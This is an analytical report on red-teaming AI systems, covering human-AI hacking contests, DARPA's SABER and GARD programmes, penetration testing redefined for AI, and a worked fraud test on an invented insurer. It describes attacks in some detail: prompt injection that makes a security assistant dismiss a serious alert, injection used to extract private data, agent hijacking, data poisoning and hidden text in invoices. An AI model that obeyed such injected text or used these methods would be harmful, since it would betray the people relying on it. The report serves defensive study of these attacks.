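Most of the evidence on human-machine teams in contests comes from puzzles. In 2026, researchers observed 41 participants at a live, on-site capture-the-flag event, where teams could use an AI agent. As the event went on, the teams handed the agent larger parts of the work. They were often held back by their own prompts, which were ineffective or left out information that the agent needed. The researchers also gave the same new puzzles to four agents that worked alone. These agents did better than most of the human teams and came second overall.

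People who give poor instructions can evidently make a team perform worse than its AI would alone. But the autonomous agents chose their own tools as well as their own prompts, so better prompting might not have closed the whole gap. Other research suggests that the human contribution changes with stronger models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that participants in an earlier RAND study gained no statistically significant benefit from AI help in hacking tasks. They conclude that the agents available by April 2026 had made such skills much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise.

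In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, compared AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same 36 puzzles. The AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but the ratio was 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. The only team to solve all 36 puzzles was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

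Teams that bring AI to a contest differ from those that don't, so they could score higher even if AI made no difference. For example, if strong teams solved 30 puzzles and casual ones three, and half of the AI-assisted teams but only a tenth of the human-only teams were strong, the AI-assisted teams would average 16.5 puzzles and the human-only teams 5.7, a ratio of almost three. Strong teams were much more likely to use agents in a 2026 contest by the same company, where 17 of the top 25 teams used them, compared with 16 of the next 75.

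The smaller ratio among the top teams fits this explanation, but it could also reflect the limit of 36 puzzles, which left little room to do better than the best human teams. Even the 1.69 doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the strongest players within the top 5% may also have been the most likely to use it. Hack The Box's chief executive says the results show that human skill is becoming more important, but the company sells training and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

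Both comparisons measure puzzle-solving, not defence under attack. A vague prompt in a puzzle contest wastes a few minutes, but on a live network it might cause an agent to shut down the company's email. People might also be more useful there, because someone has to decide which services matter most and notice when an agent's report can't be true.

The western regional offered a small live comparison among attackers. Of the eight student volunteers on the red team, four used qweary's AI tool and four did not. According to qweary, the difference in output was immense, and he himself submitted over 30 findings on the first day, compared with five to ten in a whole event before he had the tool. He built the tool and helped the students use it, and he doesn't say how they were divided into groups. He adds that some students struggled to redirect the agents when something went wrong, and that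 those who worked by hand may have learned more.

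## Red teams for whole systems: DARPA's SABER programme and civilian tests

The attackers in the student network contests could expect their methods to work, because intruders use similar ones on real networks. However, according to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, researchers have not practically demonstrated attacks on the AI in military vehicles in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025 to build an exemplary red team, which will attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in the field.

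Attacks that work in the laboratory may not work in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most demonstrations gave researchers full control of the data and access to the model's internals. Most of the printed patterns that researchers tried on four commercial cars failed. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from a study for the US Air Force, found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. But it also warned that an enemy could develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it, or break in through an ordinary software flaw first.

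### From defending models to attacking vehicles

DARPA's earlier programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), focused on defending models. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, so the programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack.

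GARD's most lasting product may be its public tools, which DARPA (2021) describes. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can run the same attacks on different defences and reproduce the results. APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Google contributed a set of defences known to be broken, called "test dummies", so that researchers can practise finding faults. GARD wound down in 2024, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

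SABER reverses most of these choices. It tests in the field, much of its work is secret, and it develops only attacks. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the programme is "not interested in defense", although the red team will share feedback with the vehicles' developers. This is narrower than the usual idea of a red team, because the definition DARPA quotes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, includes showing what works for the defenders.

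### The vehicles and the red team

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, plans two exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ground vehicle that drives itself to a destination | Drone with rotors that flies missions by itself |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, thermal |
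| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strikes, that succeed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Contractors develop the attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. A government team designs the exercises, uses the toolkit against vehicles from other research teams, and evaluates the results. Average speed as a measure leaves little room for biased judgement, but the choice of route and weather could still favour one side.

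The red team can combine four kinds of attack: physical, cyber, electronic, and attacks designed to mislead a model. Electronic attacks use directed energy, such as radio signals, to interfere with sensors. For example, the team might hack into a vehicle to steal its model, use the model to design a patch, print the patch on glare-resistant material, and place it beside the route. Or it might break into the training data store and corrupt the data, so that the retrained vehicle does well on test ranges but badly on some other terrain. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model". His diagram of a typical system marks eight places to attack, from the landscape to the link that delivers data to the finished model.

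The call for proposals says the red team will receive no passwords, hidden entry points or model weights in advance. The later list of questions and answers says there will be experiments with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Presumably the red team will get more information in some experiments than in others, and a hidden-box attacker can't even query the model. The comparison between these levels could be one of SABER's most useful results, because it would show an army how much safety it gains by keeping its models secret.

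The red team also has to consider several sensors at once. How much this protects a vehicle depends on how the vehicle combines them. Suppose an attack makes the camera report a false obstacle half the time, and makes the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, report one a tenth of the time. If these errors are independent and the vehicle slows only when both sensors agree, the attack slows it

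0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time

If it slows when either sensor reports an obstacle, the figure is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%

The second vehicle is less likely to hit a real obstacle, but it is much easier to delay.

SABER excludes attacks that bypass the AI, such as taking direct control of the steering. This keeps the programme focused on new kinds of attack, but the exercises will not measure a vehicle's overall vulnerability. The National Academies caution that traditional software and network threats often outweigh the new ones.

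### How DARPA scores the attackers

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. DARPA then measures

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ reflect the importance of each and add up to 1. DARPA wants effectiveness to be 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

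The score can rise without the vehicle becoming any easier to stop. Say an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, so P is 0.6, and T and C are both 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, effectiveness is

1 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2

If the red team then halves the time and cost, effectiveness becomes

1 / (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 2.5

This 25% gain beats the target for month six, although the vehicle still travels at 12 km/h. Counting time and cost is reasonable, since enemies are more likely to use cheap, quick attacks. But people could judge the danger only if DARPA reported the score's three parts separately. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) calls the inverse of this score a proxy for security risk. The inverse falls as attacks improve, so a lower value would have to mean a higher risk.

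The programme's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools can assess AI systems better than a team without them. The published design doesn't really isolate the effect of the tools, because it compares the team's later results with those from its first week, and by month nine the attackers will also know the vehicle much better. Adding a second team with the same practice but only the old tools would make the comparison fairer, but it would be expensive.

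The defenders' role is limited too. DARPA says there will be no "back-and-forth" between the red team and the vehicles' developers. The attackers learn from each experiment and adapt, but the exercises may provide little evidence of how quickly a competent defender could make an attack useless.

### No published results by December 2026

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but at least some contracts came later. HigherGov, which tracks government contracts, lists a two-year award to BAE Systems in February 2026. Lockheed Martin has a $4.7 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract and described the field tests as future work.

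If the 24-month schedule began in February 2026, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments could be over by now. As of early December 2026, neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published any results, so SABER's contribution so far is a test design. The lack of published results is no evidence either way about whether the attacks work, because DARPA has to approve every publication.

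### Penetration without a break-in

Civilian organisations have long paid *penetration testers* to attack their systems with permission and report how they got in. Success usually means gaining administrator access, reading restricted data or something similar. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that this standard misses attacks that change what an AI does without breaking into anything.

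Their example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. An intruder puts text in a web page or log entry that the assistant will read, telling it to treat a serious alert as a false alarm. The assistant downgrades the alert and nobody investigates. The intruder has made the assistant fail at its main job without stealing a password or changing any software on its servers.

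They define penetrating a system as getting its AI to act against one of the system's objectives, through an attack that fits a stated threat model. This excludes ordinary mistakes by the model and attacks that require access the attacker wouldn't have. The tester has to show the whole path from the attacker's action to the failed objective. This is close to measuring the system-level effect and seems a clear improvement on reporting that someone fooled the model.

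The definition depends heavily on how the organisation writes its objectives. If the rule is that the assistant must never close a serious alert by itself, an assistant that leaves the alert open at the bottom of a long list has obeyed the rule, even if no analyst ever reaches it. The paper proposes the method and works through an example, but it reports no trials on a real system.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work. It recommends starting from the harm that could occur and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. It also reports that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better.

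In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another, an AI video service relied on an outdated video-processing program that could give an attacker access to internal systems. Testing only the model would have missed this flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues give five case studies but no overall success rates, so it is hard to tell how typical these failures are.

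### Testing an invented insurer

Together, these ideas form a procedure that an ordinary company could follow, such as a hypothetical insurer that handles claims for storm damage. Its customers upload photographs and a builder's invoice. An image model estimates the cost of the damage, and a language model summarises the documents and recommends a decision. One of 12 clerks then approves or refuses the claim, and an auditor checks some of the approved claims before payment.

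The assessors first define the harm as the insurer paying for damage that never happened. They add a second objective, that the insurer wrongly refuses no more than 5% of genuine claims, because otherwise it could pass the test by refusing every claim.

Next they map every component and person between the upload and the payment, and note who can influence each one. Customers control the photographs and the invoice text. The image model's supplier controls its updates, and a clerk can override both models.

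The assessors then decide what the attacker knows and can do. NIST's 2025 taxonomy helps here because it classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The main test assumes a dishonest customer with no inside information. A second test assumes an attacker who has bought the same image model, and a third assumes a corrupt supplier. The assessors report the results of each test separately because an average would not describe any real attacker.

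For the supplier, the assessors can use an idea from the National Academies. Nobody can test every possible trigger for a hidden backdoor, but testers can simulate the failure it would cause and see whether the monitoring catches it. Here, the assessors could alter a copy of the image model so that it exaggerates all roof damage, then measure how long the auditors take to notice.

In the main test, the attackers submit fake claims, see which ones succeed, and revise the next batch. NIST's experiments on hijacking AI agents, published in January 2025, show how much adapting and retrying can help an attacker. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, but the strongest new attack, developed for the agent under test, worked 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

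The insurer's managers agree to the test in advance and mix the fake claims with real ones, so the clerks don't know which are fake. Some of the fake invoices contain hidden text saying that an engineer has already inspected the roof. The assessors also submit similar fake claims without hidden text or edited photographs, to find out how much the manipulation adds to the effect of an ordinary false claim.

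After the first round, the insurer responds. It makes clerks look at the photographs before they see the AI's summary, and it phones the builder named on each invoice. The assessors repeat the old attacks and then give the attackers two weeks to find new ones. The attackers respond by listing an accomplice's phone number as the builder's. These are the invented results:

| | First round | Old attacks after the changes | New attacks after the changes |
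|---|---|---|---|
| Fake claims submitted | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted by the image model | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| Approved by a clerk | 18 | 3 | 11 |
| Paid after the audit | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Genuine claims wrongly refused | 4% | 6% | 6% |

A test of the image model would have shown an attack success rate of about 80% throughout. A company that repeated only the old attacks would think it had cut successful fraud from 25% to 3%, when attackers who adapt still succeed 15% of the time. The changes also seem to have pushed wrongful refusals above the limit, so the insurer has more work to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such rounds break-fix cycles. They see the aim as making attacks cost more than they are worth, and don't expect the rounds to produce a perfectly secure system.

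The assessors must also report how uncertain the rates are. With 60 claims in each round, the 95% confidence intervals are about 16% to 37% for the first round and 8% to 26% for the new attacks, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few attackers wrote all the claims and the same 12 clerks read them. The assessors would need about 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1%.

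Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest wording that avoids overstating such findings. If the insurer pays a fake claim, the penetration is confirmed. If an attack works only for someone who owns the image model, the penetration is conditional. If the attack fools the model but a clerk refuses the claim, the system has shown "behavioral susceptibility". If the assessors find nothing, they report only that they observed no penetration under the conditions they tested, not that the system is secure.

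### Do the tests include people?

The insurer's test measures the clerks' decisions directly, because the clerks handle the fake claims as part of their normal work. Few of the published methods do this. The National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood, and the newer methods only partly fill that gap.

SABER's answers to applicants mention decisions by a human "on-the-loop", someone who supervises the vehicle and can intervene. The main measures are the vehicle's speed and the success of its missions. If a supervisor notices an attack and drives the vehicle to safety, it may barely slow down, and the results would look as if the AI had resisted the attack. DARPA could distinguish the supervisor's contribution from the AI's by recording every intervention and repeating some runs without a supervisor. This would be worth the effort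 because the US Army wants soldiers and robots to work in combined formations.

In the alert-sorting example, Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a summary that omits important evidence as a failure, even if a real analyst would have spotted the omission. This is cautious, but it could make a well-staffed security team look as vulnerable as a careless one.

Microsoft's testers often play the users. They have posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and they consult specialists when they can't judge the danger of an answer. They also showed that someone could build a system to run a telephone scam by connecting a language model to speech software, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no measurement of how many people would fall for it. NIST's hijacking tests score only the agent's actions and don't measure whether a user would have stopped it.

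Testing people properly is awkward because staff who know about a test will be unusually alert, but those who aren't told may feel that their employer has tricked them. The insurer can reduce that feeling by telling clerks that tests happen from time to time and promising not to punish individuals. A hospital can't safely leave a forged scan in a real patient's file, so it would have to accept a less realistic test.

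### The price of realism

Field tests are expensive. The three SABER contracts with known values come to about $12.6 million, or roughly $1.6 million for each of the eight experiments, before counting the government team or the vehicles. They also produce few runs, under conditions that nobody can fully repeat. If mud, light and weather make a vehicle's average speed vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 km/h, then comparing ten runs under attack with ten normal runs gives a standard error of

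3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.3 km/h

An attack that slows the vehicle by less than about 2.7 km/h would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Simulations like GARD's, by contrast, are cheap to repeat, and anyone can check the results, but the National Academies consider performance on benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks. A limited budget is probably best spent searching for attacks in simulation and trying the most promising ones in the field. A few field tests should also go to attacks that failed in simulation, since otherwise nobody would learn when the simulation overestimates the defence.

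Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared its openness to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a method has helped improve it. SABER can't simply copy this, because publishing a working attack on a vehicle that soldiers are about to use would help their enemies. But outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a test was well run.

AI companies face a similar conflict, which Anthropic has tried to address by bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The update also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six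 members and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their findings.

The right to publish conclusions does not always include the right to publish the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, not its security, but it shows how the arrangement works. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

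METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. DARPA could do something similar for SABER, without revealing how any attack works, by publishing the number of runs, the attackers' level of access, the change in speed or mission success with its margin of error, and a list of what it has withheld.
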